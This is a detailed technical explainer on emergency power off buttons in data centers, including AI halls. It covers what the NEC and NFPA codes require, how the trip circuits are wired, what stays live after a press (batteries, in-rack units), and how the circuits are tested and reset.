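The narrow reading could be expensive. Solar365's *708-Critical Operations Power Systems* reproduces the 2008 text, which requires a backup source that can run the critical load for at least 72 hours. A site with one day's fuel would presumably need to store about three times as much.

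The wording supports the broad reading. Articles 645 and 708 have separate definitions, one for IT systems and one for power systems, and Danowski found no stated requirement that a facility meeting the first also meet the second. Holt gives no reasons for connecting them, but the likely explanation is that they are so similar. The 2008 text in IEEE's *Article 708* lists the same four reasons for continuous operation, in the same order.

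Even Holt's reading wouldn't necessarily exclude private companies, because Article 708 also mentions "business continuity". When the NFPA was drafting the rules for critical power systems, under the number 585, Electrical Contractor discussed them alongside data centers for stock markets, credit card companies and banks. But the magazine explained that the draft would apply only to facilities, or parts of them, that the AHJ required to comply. Under the narrow reading, then, an owner might not qualify simply by declaring the business important.

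In practice, the AHJ's opinion matters more than either commentator's. A company that runs records for hospitals should find it fairly easy to argue that its system requires continuous operation. A company that trains AI models would have a harder time, because it can usually resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy. It would still lose time and money, and the AHJ would have to decide whether that loss is enough to make continuous operation necessary.

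### The alternative in NFPA 75

This dispute does not arise under NFPA 75, because its clause 11.4.5.4.2, which NFPA reprints among the proposals for the next edition, does not mention critical systems. An online game company that meets the five criteria therefore has the same right to omit the remote controls as an emergency call center.

The criteria closely follow the NEC's conditions. The operator needs an approved procedure, qualified people who are continuously available, smoke detection, an approved fire protection system and suitable cables under any raised floor. The criteria differ from the NEC's in that the detection and fire protection systems must follow the rules in chapter 9 of NFPA 75, and the cable criterion is easier to meet because any installation that complies with the NEC satisfies it.

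However, the clause exempts the game company only from NFPA 75. If the company has used Article 645 to run flexible cords under its floor, it must also satisfy section 645.10 of the NEC, and it can't use part (B) unless its system counts as critical. If it has instead wired the room to the ordinary rules, the NEC doesn't require a button and NFPA 75's alternative is enough.

| Wiring in an ordinary IT equipment room | Where NFPA 75 does not apply | Where NFPA 75 applies |
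|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | Neither document requires a button | The operator can use clause 11.4.5.4.2 |
| Article 645 | The operator can use 645.10(B), but only for a critical system | The operator must satisfy both 645.10(B) and clause 11.4.5.4.2 |

The table leaves out Article 685 and any local amendments.

Removing the button doesn't remove every shutdown control. Some computer rooms have systems that put out fires by flooding the room with gas. Under the 2013 edition of NFPA 75, which Danowski quotes, releasing the gas must also disconnect all the electronic equipment, unless the risk assessment shows a need for continuous power. Danowski recommends documenting that assessment and, where the standard is law, getting the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) to approve it.

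Smoke detectors could still shut down the cooling in a hall without a button, and the servers would overheat if they kept running. The International Mechanical Code, a widely adopted model code for ventilation and similar systems, requires smoke detectors that shut down large air handlers, but exempts those that can't spread smoke beyond the room. That exemption covers most ordinary computer room cooling. Another NFPA standard, 90A, requires smoke detectors to stop the fans and has no equivalent exemption, according to Danowski.

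### Article 685 and orderly shutdown

Some industrial processes are dangerous to stop suddenly. Article 685 of the NEC covers electrical systems that need an orderly shutdown, done in a particular sequence to protect people and equipment. Consulting-Specifying Engineer gives nuclear power plants and paper mills as examples.

The 2005 NEC exempted installations that qualified under Article 685 from the EPO requirement, well before the AFCOM campaign succeeded. NFPA 75 also accepts these installations and exempts their UPS equipment from its rules on disconnecting means. To qualify, an operator must show that an orderly shutdown is necessary, ensure that only qualified people maintain and supervise the system, and provide safeguards that the AHJ finds acceptable.

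Consulting-Specifying Engineer presents this as an option for designers who want to use Article 645's wiring rules without installing a button, but most data centers seem unlikely to qualify. Losing power suddenly can corrupt data and may damage some machines, but it doesn't normally endanger anyone. Pilosov, a self-described "armchair engineer", thought the exception was meant for systems such as chemical plant controls and doubted that it applied to data centers. A computer room that controls a chemical plant would have a much stronger case, because stopping its computers could make the plant unsafe.

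If an ordinary data center persuaded its AHJ, the extra cost might be small, since it probably already has qualified staff and shutdown procedures. But the designer would depend on an official accepting an unusual argument. Since 2011, section 645.10(B) has usually been a more natural option for an operator with a good case for continuous service.

### How many data centers have a button?

There appears to be no published count of how many large data centers or AI data centers have EPOs. The available evidence comes mostly from standards and individual sites.

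The TIA-942 design standard requires an EPO only where the AHJ does, according to *The computer room of a data center does not have an EPO*, a guide from the data center training company EPI. This is true at all four of the standard's rating levels, so a site certified at the highest level may have a button at every exit or none at all, depending on local rules and the owner's preference.

Facebook published the design of its data center in Prineville, Oregon, through the Open Compute Project, an initiative to share plans for data centers and hardware. *Data Center v1.0* (Park, 2011) describes overhead power lines to the servers, a system that samples the air for early signs of smoke, and sprinklers whose pipes hold nitrogen until they are needed. Power and cooling air both come from above, so Facebook had little reason to want Article 645's concessions for cables under a floor. The chapter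 on electrical design doesn't mention an EPO. The building may still have one, because a summary of a design could easily omit a button, and the designers also had to follow local amendments to the NEC.

Newer AI halls may have even less use for the space under the floor. In a proposal that NFPA published, Kaiser, the fire protection contractor, notes that builders more commonly run the pipes for liquid-cooled servers overhead than through a raised floor. If the power and data cables also run overhead, the operator can follow the ordinary wiring rules with little inconvenience. It's therefore plausible that many AI halls have no button, but this is an inference from how people build them. An insurer, a local ordinance or the owner's safety policy could still require one. The traditional arrangement also remains in use, for example in the server room at UC San Diego, which has a button at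 each exit.

### What replaces the button

An operator who uses section 645.10(B) or NFPA 75's alternative must still be able to cut the power. McCluer and Kaufman stress that someone must remove the electrical energy before firefighters can safely put out an electrical fire. The exemption lets staff do this with less interruption to computing, perhaps by shutting down one part of a room.

The code doesn't specify the steps, but the procedure has to deal with the same backup equipment that makes the main breaker ineffective. In a hall with A and B feeds, for example, staff would need to know which breakers disconnect each feed after its UPS, how to stop the fans, and how to check that the racks have no power.

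Telephone exchanges have more experience of working this way. Their fire standard, NFPA 76, requires a disconnection plan instead of an EPO, and gives firefighters four points for interrupting the power so that they can cut only as much as the fire requires. McMenamin and colleagues describe plans that use reflective floor markings to lead firefighters to these points and back out. The telephone industry also trains local fire departments to use them. McMenamin and colleagues report that fire departments have received the plans well, but all three writers worked in or around the power equipment business and were arguing against EPOs for exchanges.

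If a data center opts out of Article 645 and NFPA 75 doesn't apply either, neither one requires the operator to write a shutdown procedure or keep anyone available at night. The operator may do both anyway, but a fire crew could find a room that lawfully has no button and nobody there who understands the wiring.

Under section 645.10(B) and the NFPA 75 alternative, by contrast, the operator must have both the procedure and the people in place at all times, and must keep the procedure up to date after the AHJ approves it. If contractors add a third UPS and nobody updates the instructions, staff could follow every step correctly and still leave some racks live.

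## How pressing the button opens the breakers

An EPO button is part of a low-voltage control circuit, separate from the circuits that carry the servers' electricity. Pressing it makes the control circuit open much larger switches elsewhere, shut down the UPS and stop the fans. EPI lists other names for this function, including emergency shutdown, remote shutdown and remote emergency power off (REPO), so a room's drawings may show an EPO without using the term.

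### From the button to each device

The signal usually takes three steps:

1. Someone presses the button, which closes or opens a pair of contacts in the control circuit.
2. The change operates relays, which are small electrically operated switches, in a control panel. A panel with many relays can copy one signal onto many pairs of wires.
3. Each pair of wires runs to one device, and the devices act at nearly the same time.

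Manufacturers' wiring rules prevent several UPSs from sharing a single wire to the EPO button. APC's *How do I use an EPO (emergency power off) switch* requires a dedicated pair of wires to each UPS. A GE manual requires a separate contact for each unit when several UPSs work in parallel. Eaton's *UPS 225* also prohibits tying the remote EPO switch into any other circuit.

In a small installation, one box can signal every device that has to shut down. APC's *Emergency Power Off System* describes a wall-mounted button that can signal up to eight APC devices and one from another maker, such as an upstream breaker. Installers can link several boxes to put a button at each exit. A large hall has far more devices to switch off. In the Argonne design, the six power pods in one hall contain 24 UPS modules, 24 battery cabinets and 72 PDUs, which is 120 devices, not counting cooling. A designer can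 have the button open a few large breakers near the UPS outputs instead of one in every PDU, so that it has fewer devices to signal.

Those breakers normally open by themselves when too much current flows through them. Many also have a **shunt trip**, an extra coil that releases the breaker's latch when the relay panel applies voltage to the coil. A spring then forces the contacts apart. Some PDUs have their own EPO terminals. An APC manual reproduced in ManualsOnline's *Installation Procedures* describes a PDU that accepts a closing contact, an opening contact or a 24-volt signal if the installer sets its switches to match.

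Other rooms use a **contactor**, a heavy switch operated by an electromagnet. In *Never push the Big Red Button*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Satchell (2021) described data centers where the button opened a contactor in a breaker panel, turning off every circuit in that panel. The lights and door locks kept power because they were on other circuits.

Relays stop the fans through each cooling unit's motor controls. Fire and smoke dampers commonly have a spring that closes them when their motors lose power, so the panel only has to cut that power.

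### Why the UPS and its battery need their own signals

If an EPO cut only the incoming power, the servers would keep running on the UPS battery, as they do when the main breaker is opened. Nova Electric's *Emergency Power Off (EPO) Option for Galaxy Series UPS Systems* describes one solution, a special breaker in the UPS's battery circuit that the EPO signal also trips.

Larger UPSs have a dedicated EPO input. On the GE unit, the signal opens five contactors and shuts down the rectifier, the inverter and the static switch. The static switch is an electronic path that can connect the load directly to the incoming supply if the inverter fails. If the EPO stopped only the inverter, the static switch could keep the racks live. With all three stopped, the UPS shuts off "without going to battery" (Schneider Electric, *What is EPO in Smart-UPS SRT?*).

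According to an Emerson manual on ManualsOnline, the EPO shuts down the UPS's rectifier, inverter and static bypass but leaves its input connected. To remove all power from the UPS, the upstream feeder breakers must also open. Otherwise, the input terminals inside the UPS cabinet stay live even though the racks have lost power.

The battery holds its voltage for as long as it has charge, so the only protection is to disconnect it from everything else. Schneider Electric's *Input Contacts and Output Relays* describes a UPS that does this by sending a signal to a trip coil on the battery breaker. The signal is at most 24 volts and 0.4 amps, which is less than 10 watts.

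Opening a breaker on the output side is also useful. Many sites have a maintenance bypass, a set of switches that feeds the racks directly while technicians work on the UPS. If someone presses the button during that work, shutting down the UPS leaves the racks powered, because their power no longer passes through it. A breaker between the bypass and the racks cuts power from either path.

Section 645.11 of the NEC, which NFPA 75 copies, extends the requirement for disconnecting means to a UPS inside the IT equipment room and to its supply and output circuits. The disconnecting means must also disconnect the battery from its load. The rule exempts sources of 750 volt-amperes or less, roughly enough for one or two servers, and installations that qualify under Article 685.

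The battery rule does not cover a UPS in a separate electrical room, which is where many large sites put theirs. The button must still cut power to the servers, but it could do so at the UPS output and leave the batteries next door connected. In a submission that NFPA published, Charles Macaulay of Microsoft proposed extending the rule to these rooms. It would also require the disconnecting means to separate "the UPS", instead of "the battery", from its load. His stated aim was to simplify the text. But the new wording seems to let an operator leave the battery connected to the UPS, so a fire crew in the battery room could have less protection than the present rule gives a crew in the server room.

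### The button is not the disconnecting means

The electrical code distinguishes the disconnecting means, which is the breaker, switch or contactor that interrupts the current, from the remote disconnect control, which is the button and its wiring. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024) defines a remote disconnect control as a device and its wiring that operate the disconnecting means indirectly, through a relay or something similar. The draft also removed a label that limited the definition to Article 645, because the panel intended to use the term elsewhere in the code. People in the industry often call the EPO system itself a disconnecting means. For example, the summary of Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015), a white paper by Stephen McCluer, describes an EPO system as a control mechanism "formally known as a 'disconnecting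 means.'"

At 480 volts, a 2.5-megawatt pod draws about 3,000 amps, while the contacts behind a typical button handle a few amps at most. A switch that could interrupt 3,000 amps would be large and impractical to install beside an exit.

Pressing the button doesn't prove that the breakers opened, because a breaker can jam or a relay can fail. Before touching the wiring, an electrician has to go to the breaker, make sure nobody can close it again, and test for voltage. A fire crew has less time but has the same reason to ask someone to confirm that the racks have no power.

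The 2026 NEC has a similar rule for the service disconnect, the switch that separates a building from the utility supply. Krueger (2026), in *Modernizing the Code's Structure*, reports that section 230.70(F) now lets a remote control operate the service disconnect but does not let that control count as the disconnect. The section permits such a control but does not require every data center to have a building-wide button. A remote control that opened only the service disconnect would leave the UPS running.

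A nearby change, in Section 230.70(D), may help fire crews more. It requires a plaque or directory beside the service disconnect showing where to disconnect the building's other energy sources. According to Krueger, the earlier requirement applied only to homes. At a data center, the plaque could show a crew where to disconnect the generators and perhaps the UPS.

### What a broken wire does

Designers can wire the trip circuit in two opposite ways, and the choice determines what happens when the circuit fails. The application note *Emergency Power-Off Circuits* (2022), from the power equipment maker MTE Corporation, compares them.

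In a shunt trip circuit, the coil normally has no voltage. Pressing the button closes a contact, which sends voltage to the coil and opens the breaker. In an undervoltage circuit, the coil normally has voltage and holds the breaker's latch in place. Pressing the button opens a contact, which cuts the voltage and opens the breaker.

| Fault in the control circuit | Shunt trip circuit | Undervoltage circuit |
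|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks or comes loose | The servers keep running, but the button no longer works | The breaker opens and the servers lose power |
| A fuse blows | The same | The same |
| The control supply fails | The button does not work until the supply returns | The breaker opens, unless stored energy covers the gap |
| The control voltage dips briefly | Nothing, unless someone presses the button at that moment | The breaker may open |

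With a shunt trip circuit, a fault in the EPO leaves the servers running but may keep the button from working in an emergency. MTE notes that the circuit is rugged and not prone to accidental tripping, but a fault can go unnoticed for weeks or months until someone presses the button. With an undervoltage circuit, the same fault shuts down the room immediately. Engineers call this circuit fail-safe, although it is safe only in the sense that the power goes off. Neither circuit can open a breaker whose mechanism has seized.

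MTE's compromise is to run the undervoltage coil on direct current and add a capacitor that holds the voltage up for about 15 seconds. This keeps the breaker closed during brief dips and during the 10 seconds or so that emergency power typically takes to start. If the supply is still off when the capacitor runs down, the breaker opens.

If the utility supply fails and the generator doesn't start, the UPS batteries could carry the servers for another 5 to 15 minutes, long enough for staff to save work or fix the generator. But an EPO that trips when its control circuit loses power would shut the servers down after 15 seconds. Designers can avoid this by feeding the control circuit from the UPS or from its own battery.

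A shunt trip circuit needs a backed-up supply for a different reason. If the ordinary building supply powers it, a fire crew might open the main breaker, press the EPO button and get no response while the batteries are still feeding the racks. The button would work again only after the generator started.

NFPA 75 addresses part of this weakness. Where the disconnecting means needs power to operate, clause 9.2.7 requires the fire alarm control panel to supervise that power. Trouble signals must appear at a location where someone is always on duty, so staff are alerted if the control supply fails. Monitoring the supply would not by itself detect a broken wire between a relay and a trip coil, so the designer would have to arrange for the panel to monitor the wiring as well.

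A room may use both methods at once. ManualsOnline's *EPO Input* describes an Emerson UPS whose remote input accepts either a contact that closes or one that opens. APC's older SUA and SURT models accept only a contact that closes, while its SMX and SRT models accept either. The GE unit uses a contact that opens. One Schneider UPS can drive either kind of coil on its battery breaker, but Schneider Electric's *Overview of Input Contacts and Output Relays* describes another that can drive only a shunt trip.

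Fail-safe wiring at the button therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole EPO system fail-safe, so each part of the system needs its own check. A broken wire at the button might shut down the UPS properly, while a broken wire at the battery breaker would leave the battery connected without warning.

### Shutdowns that need no button

The fire alarm panel can also activate the EPO, as EPI notes, so that the equipment has no power when sprinklers or hoses wet it. The main codes also require certain automatic shutdowns, but these shutdowns don't all switch off the same equipment.

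| Event | What must stop | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Release of extinguishing gas (NFPA 75) | Power to all electronic equipment | The risk assessment shows a need for continuous power |
| Release of extinguishing gas (NFPA 75) | Air handlers that would exhaust the gas | Units that do not exhaust it |
| Smoke in the supply air (NFPA 90A) | The fans of that system | No exemption for systems that serve a single room |
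| Smoke in the return air (International Mechanical Code) | The air distribution system | Systems that cannot spread smoke beyond the room |

Clause 9.4.2.1 of NFPA 75 requires that a release of fire-suppression gas also cut power to the electronic equipment. The circuit that releases the gas can signal the EPO's relay panel at the same time. In EC&M, Danowski explains that removing the power may limit the fire's spread and help the gas put it out. A damaged cable that still carries current can stay hot enough to reignite once the gas disperses.

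The exception depends on the risk assessment, in which the assessors must compare the danger of leaving the equipment on with the harm from switching it off. Danowski gives hospitals and emergency services as examples where a loss of power could endanger the public. An operator who keeps the power on must post signs at every entrance to the IT equipment area, warning that electrical equipment will stay energized after the gas system activates or someone disconnects the main supply.

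Some owners may not have the documented risk assessment needed to support this exception. In *Applying NFPA 75 in data centers*, published in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, fire protection engineer Mark Aaby notes that the 2013 edition referred to the risk assessment only in the decision to apply the standard and in the exception for gas release. He found that private owners routinely apply the standard as a fixed set of rules. Several federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, require the standard in their own design criteria without mentioning an assessment. An owner who has never done an assessment would presumably have to do one before leaving the servers on during a gas release.

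A false alarm could therefore both release expensive gas and shut down the room. NFPA 75's explanatory notes try to prevent this by recommending less sensitive detectors for releasing gas than for giving a warning. The notes measure smoke by how much light it blocks over one foot. In return air in a room with up to 30 air changes an hour, they recommend these levels:

- no more than 0.2 percent for an early warning to staff
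- no more than 1.5 percent for closing dampers
- more than 2.5 percent, and up to 4 percent, for releasing gas

So the system releases the gas only when the smoke is more than twelve times as dense as the level that alerts the staff. The notes also recommend some form of confirmation, so that one detector can't release the gas alone.

**Fan shutdown.** NFPA 90A and the International Mechanical Code both require smoke detectors in air systems that move more than 2,000 cubic feet a minute. Danowski, quoting the 2015 editions, explains that NFPA 90A requires a detector in the supply air, after the filters, while the mechanical code requires one in the return air, before the filters. A designer working under both may need detectors on each side of the same cooling unit.

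Unless its exemption applies, the mechanical code requires that smoke at one cooling unit stop every unit connected to the same supply or return space. Where the units share the space under the floor, in practice that means all the cooling in the hall. Rooftop units outside the room, for example, don't qualify for the exemption.

Under these rules, the fans stop but the servers keep running. After a cooling failure, hot aisles, the spaces behind the racks where the servers blow their exhaust, can reach 150°F (66°C), according to NFPA 75's notes. Many servers shut themselves down before they reach a damaging temperature, but a designer who accepts automatic fan shutdown should plan for how the servers will respond.

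The rule for stopping fans when the gas is released is narrower. Danowski points out that a data center's main cooling units usually recirculate air rather than exhaust it, so they can keep running. They have to stop if they would push the gas into a space the gas system wasn't sized to protect, such as the area under the floor, because that would dilute the gas around the fire.

Oleg Tsyganok of AIM-SAFENET proposed adding non-mandatory explanatory text to the next edition of NFPA 75 about a branded automatic system that combines fiber-optic sensors with AI-driven prediction. The system could cut the power at three voltage levels in less than one cycle of the alternating current, which is about 17 milliseconds in the US. The submission includes no test results. If such a system did work that quickly, nobody could intervene before a mistaken prediction shut down the room.

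### Testing a circuit that nobody wants to operate

The only complete test of an EPO is to press the button and see whether everything loses power. The best time to do this is before the servers arrive, when a mistake does little harm and the crew can check every breaker, battery and fan. The test can reveal wiring errors that are hard to spot on a drawing. For example, the EPO input on the GE unit does nothing until the installer enables it, so a site could have a working button connected to a UPS that doesn't respond.

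Operators have strong reasons to put off repeating that test in a working room. It would stop all the computing at once, and equipment that has run for years may fail to restart. David Greenwald, a fire protection engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, told NFPA that downtime could cost several million dollars a day. Kaiser, the fire protection contractor, values the equipment in an AI data center at more than $8 million a rack.

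Sprinkler engineers have the same problem with preaction systems, which keep water out of the pipes above the servers until a detector responds. Another NFPA standard requires a full trip test of these systems every three years. Macaulay has proposed adding a valve just above the preaction valve so that staff can run the whole test, including the part most likely to fail, while the water stays in a riser room outside the IT equipment area.

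An operator can test an EPO in sections. In a data hall with two power paths, A and B, technicians can trip A's breakers with real signals while that path is out of service for maintenance, and test B the same way when it is out of service. Between these tests, they can inspect the relay panel and measure the control voltage.

Separate tests don't show that a single press would open both paths together. A relay shared by the two feeds might work in each test but fail when it has to drive everything at once. An operator who never runs the full test is relying on the design drawings for evidence that both paths would open.

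Changes to the room add to the risk. NFPA 75 requires an evaluation of the fire detection and extinguishing systems whenever someone alters an IT equipment area, but that clause doesn't mention the disconnecting means. If contractors add a PDU and forget its EPO wiring, the PDU may stay live when someone presses the button, and earlier tests won't have covered it. Even replacing the button can be disruptive, because Eaton tells installers to turn the UPS off and remove all its power sources before they wire a remote switch.

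### Turning the power back on

Releasing the button does not restore the power. A tripped breaker stays open until someone closes it, and a UPS that has received an EPO signal generally stays off until someone restarts it. This prevents the room from becoming live again while people are inside dealing with the emergency.

Staff first have to confirm that the danger is over and clear the signal. Clearing it may require a key, as it does at UC San Diego. The next steps depend on the equipment. On the GE unit, someone must close the EPO contact again and then press a reset key on the control panel before the UPS can restart. Schneider Electric's *Symmetra PX1-PX2; What happens when PX1, PX2 and 250/500K PX is EPO'd* explains that on the smaller models the EPO turns the system's enable switch to off, so someone presumably has to turn it back on.

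How a UPS restarts also depends on the incoming supply, according to a manual on ManualsLib for a small Tripp Lite UPS. If the supply is present, the UPS restarts in bypass mode after someone clears the EPO signal and presses the on button. If the supply was off when the EPO operated, restoring it brings the UPS back only to standby. Staff in a hall with 24 UPS modules would have to follow the right sequence for each one.

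In the rooms that Satchell described, staff turned off every breaker in the panel before resetting the contactor, then turned them on one at a time. Computer power supplies draw a surge of current when they start, and thousands starting together could trip the breakers again. Switching on one circuit at a time also shows which circuit has a fault. The button probably stopped the cooling too, so staff have to restart the cooling before most of the servers.

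## What loses power and what stays live

A working EPO turns off the servers and the fans that cool them but leaves a lot of other equipment live, some of it in the same room. How much stays live depends mainly on which breakers the designer connected to the button, because everything on the supply side of an open breaker stays energized.

### One hall after a press

A hypothetical data hall has A and B power feeds. Its UPSs and their batteries are in an electrical room next door, and its racks have small batteries of their own. Both air and liquid cool the servers. The emergency power off button trips the breakers at the UPS outputs, shuts down the UPSs, opens the battery breakers and stops the hall's fans.

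| Equipment | After the press | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage | Off | In-rack batteries may run them for a few more minutes |
| Network switches in the hall | Off | The same |
| The hall's own air handlers | Off | Cooling may have a separate button that nobody pressed |
| Pumps for liquid cooling | Depends on the design | The codes don't clearly cover them |
| Cooling plant shared with the building | On | A designer may choose to stop it |
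| Lights and wall outlets | On | Some rooms cut every circuit |
| Door locks | On | The same |
| Fire alarm and gas release | On | They normally have their own backup battery |
| UPS batteries | Disconnected but still charged | The battery breaker may have no trip signal |
| Upstream switchgear and transformers | On | Someone must open them separately |
| Generators | Ready to start | They run if the utility supply also fails |
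| Site-scale batteries | On | They have their own disconnects |
| Other halls | On | They may lose network links that pass through this hall |

The servers shut down whether the button trips a breaker inside each PDU or breakers in the electrical room, but the choice affects firefighters' safety. If the breakers are in the PDUs, the heavy cables that feed the PDUs stay live across the room. Tripping breakers in the electrical room cuts power to those cables too, which makes it safer for firefighters to pull up the floor.

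Data centers also differ in whether the EPO cuts power to the lights and convenience outlets. In those where Satchell worked, both stayed on, so a monitor or portable fan plugged into the wall would have kept running. The EPO at UC San Diego cuts both. NFPA 75 requires emergency lighting in IT equipment areas, so people should still be able to find the exit if the normal lights go out.

The generators normally stay off after someone presses the EPO button because the transfer switch still detects a healthy utility supply, even though breakers downstream have cut off the servers. A generator that was already running would keep running with a smaller load.

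### Disconnecting a battery does not empty it

Section 645.11 of the NEC and section 11.5.1 of NFPA 75 require the EPO only to disconnect the UPS battery from its load, usually the UPS's inverter. The battery keeps its charge, and the terminals and cables on its side of the breaker stay at full voltage. A wrench dropped across those terminals would cause the same short circuit as before the EPO button was pressed. Neither document requires the EPO to discharge the battery, which would be hard to do quickly because the stored energy would have to be released, usually as heat.

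The amount of energy is easy to estimate by multiplying power by time. A 10-megawatt hall with five minutes of battery has:

10,000 kilowatts × 5/60 hours = 833 kilowatt-hours

That is roughly what an average American home uses in four weeks. Draining it in an hour would take an 833-kilowatt heater.

A more realistic example is the 15-megawatt hall in the Argonne design, whose batteries would deliver 1,250 to 3,750 kilowatt-hours over the usual 5 to 15 minutes of backup. Spread over 24 battery cabinets, that is about 52 to 156 kilowatt-hours each.

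AI training makes the charge remaining in UPS batteries harder to predict. The processors in a training cluster can swing together between near idle and full load within milliseconds, and some UPSs now use their batteries to smooth these swings. *Rethinking battery roles in AI data centres* (Raggi, 2026) describes operators keeping the charge between set limits, such as 50 and 95 percent. The UPS uses the charge above the lower limit for smoothing and reserves the rest for outages.

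If the 10-megawatt hall must always have five minutes of power in reserve, and its battery can't drop below 50 percent charge, a full battery must hold about 1,667 kilowatt-hours. Pressing the emergency power off button could then leave anywhere from 833 to 1,583 kilowatt-hours in the cabinets. Raggi manages large power products at Vertiv, which sells this equipment, but the arithmetic applies to any battery used for both jobs.

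UPSs also store energy in capacitors, which can stay charged for a while after the UPS shuts down. Technicians therefore have to wait for the capacitors to discharge and then test for voltage before working inside the cabinet.

Opening the breaker also can't stop thermal runaway that has already begun in a lithium-ion battery. Chemical reactions inside a damaged cell heat it and may set off the cells around it, even when the battery is disconnected from the servers.

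### The exemption for small sources

The UPS rule exempts power sources limited to 750 volt-amperes or less, whether the source is a small UPS or a battery circuit built into the electronic equipment. Volt-amperes are volts multiplied by amps, so at 120 volts the limit is a little over 6 amps. For most modern servers, the number of volt-amperes is close to the number of watts.

A room can therefore comply with the rule and still contain a few devices that stay on after someone presses the EPO button, such as a small UPS on a shelf that protects a network switch. Storage equipment can also have internal batteries. Celestica's *Battery Backup Unit (BBU)* describes one that powers a single storage controller for a few seconds after the main supply fails, and warns that it can deliver more than 240 volt-amperes.

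The exemption doesn't make such a source safe to touch, even if the EPO worked exactly as the designer intended.

### Batteries inside the racks

Many newer racks have a battery unit, often called a battery backup unit (BBU), that powers the rack during a short loss of supply, alongside or instead of a central UPS. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* explains that in an outage the system needs time to detect the problem, save important data and move work to another server, probably in a different data center.

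Batteries supply the direct current that processors run on, so a battery in the rack can feed the servers without an inverter. Operators can also add battery capacity as they add racks, instead of buying all of it when the building opens.

The changeover is quick and automatic. Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification*, describe how it works in a rack design that Meta contributed to the Open Compute Project:

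1. In normal operation, power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current. They hold a shared metal conductor, the bus bar, at about 51 volts. The battery's regulated voltage is 48 volts, so the power supplies carry the servers.
2. The alternating current stops. Each 3-kilowatt power supply has 60 joules of stored energy, which lasts 20 milliseconds at full load.
3. After about 10 milliseconds, when half of that energy is gone, the power supply lowers its output by 3 volts.
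4. The bus bar is now at the battery's voltage, and the battery carries the servers.

The specification's stated aim is for power to "flow naturally" without depending on software. This makes the rack more reliable in an outage, but it also keeps the servers running after an EPO opens a breaker upstream of the rack. The breaker cuts off the alternating current, as a utility failure does, and the battery takes over within 20 milliseconds. To stop the servers, the EPO must also signal the battery unit, as it must with a central UPS.

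Manufacturers can give rack-mounted batteries an EPO input. The drawings in Vertiv's *SAG588706000 Rev H 12VDC Power System*, dated 2017, show a rack power system with lithium-ion battery modules and an EPO input on its controller. Data cables link the controller to further shelves of batteries, so one EPO signal might be enough for a whole rack. A 10-megawatt hall with 130-kilowatt racks would have about 77 racks and need at least that many signals. Someone would have to run and test the wires, and remember to do the same for every rack added later.

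A room EPO shuts off in-rack batteries only if the designer arranged for it to. An operator can't tell from the button whether it does. The drawings should show whether there is a signal to each rack, and a test should show whether it works.

### How long a rack keeps running

A 130-kilowatt rack that runs on batteries for 90 seconds uses 3.25 kilowatt-hours. Real products come close to this. Delta's *Battery Backup System* gives ratings for a 33-kilowatt battery shelf that has aged for six years. Delta also lists smaller units.

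| Battery | Power and time | Energy delivered |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 kW module | 3 kW for 4 minutes | 0.2 kWh |
| One 15 kW shelf | 15 kW for 4 minutes | 1 kWh |
| One 33 kW shelf at full power | 33 kW for 90 seconds | 0.83 kWh |
| The same shelf at lower power | 24 kW for 4 minutes | 1.6 kWh |
| Four 33 kW shelves at full power | 132 kW for 90 seconds | 3.3 kWh |

The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical rack, not a configuration that Delta lists. The 15-kilowatt shelf has six modules, five to carry the load and one spare, according to Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 4*.

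The 33-kilowatt shelf delivers almost twice as much energy at the lower power as it does at full power. So when it stops after 90 seconds at full power, it may still hold a substantial charge. Partly idle servers draw less power, so they could run for much longer than 90 seconds.

A fire crew that arrives ten minutes after someone presses the EPO button would probably find these racks off even if the EPO never signaled the batteries. The delay matters most to someone in the room at the time, such as a technician who needs the power off immediately because a colleague is receiving a shock from a live bus bar.

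### Whether the rules cover in-rack batteries

An operator could argue that the UPS rule doesn't apply to a battery shelf. UL's *Uninterruptible power supply UPS system retrofitting/replacing new batteries* notes that the 2020 NEC defined a UPS as a supply of alternating current. A battery shelf supplies direct current, so it falls outside that definition.

Two provisions suggest that the disconnection rule covers large batteries built into electronic equipment. Section 645.10 requires a means of disconnecting power to all electronic equipment in the room or zone, and a server running on a battery still has power. The exemption for small sources also mentions "battery circuits integral to electronic equipment", and there would be little reason to exempt small batteries if the rule didn't apply to large ones. A single 3-kilowatt module is about four times the exemption's limit, and a 33-kilowatt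 shelf is 44 times.

These replies seem stronger than the argument from the definition, but the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) would have to decide. Under the NEC, the question arises only if the designer has chosen Article 645. In *UPS Disconnect Switch*, a thread on Mike Holt's forum for electricians, one contributor wrote that designers of new data centers had very rarely chosen it in the last 10 to 15 years. That is one person's impression, though it fits the move toward overhead cables. Where NFPA 75 applies, the same question arises under its own version of the rule, whatever wiring the designer chose.

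The NEC's general battery rules may not require a disconnect for in-rack batteries either. EC&M's *The NEC and Storage Batteries*, which covers the edition after 2011, explains that a battery system of more than 50 volts needs a disconnecting means within sight. In-rack batteries usually operate at 48 to 50 volts, so they fall just outside that requirement.

Macaulay's published submission to NFPA, which proposes rewriting the UPS rule, also covers batteries in racks. Batteries built into IT equipment would have to comply with section 8.3 of the standard, which requires a laboratory to include the battery in the equipment's certification and the operator to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The proposal would also add a section titled "ITE Rack-Mounted Battery Back-up Units (BBUs)", which contains only the word "Reserved".

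The proposal classifies in-rack battery units as a separate kind of equipment but does not state whether an EPO must disconnect them. If the committee adopted it unchanged, an operator could argue that a battery shelf belongs in the new, empty section and that no specific rule covers it yet. An inspector could respond that the general duty to disconnect all electronic equipment still applies. The committee could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence about disconnection before it publishes the next edition.

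Richard Kluge, writing for the telecommunications standards body ATIS, suggested limiting built-in lithium batteries to 25 grams, measured by lithium content, to reduce the risk of fire spreading. Kluge compares this size to a laptop battery. The limit might keep large batteries out of individual servers, but a separate battery shelf may not count as "integral" to a server.

### Direct current at 800 volts

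AI racks are outgrowing 48-volt power because they draw so much power that supplying it at low voltage requires very high current. A 1-megawatt rack at 50 volts would need 20,000 amps, and the copper to carry it would take up much of the rack. At 800 volts, the same rack would need 1,250 amps.

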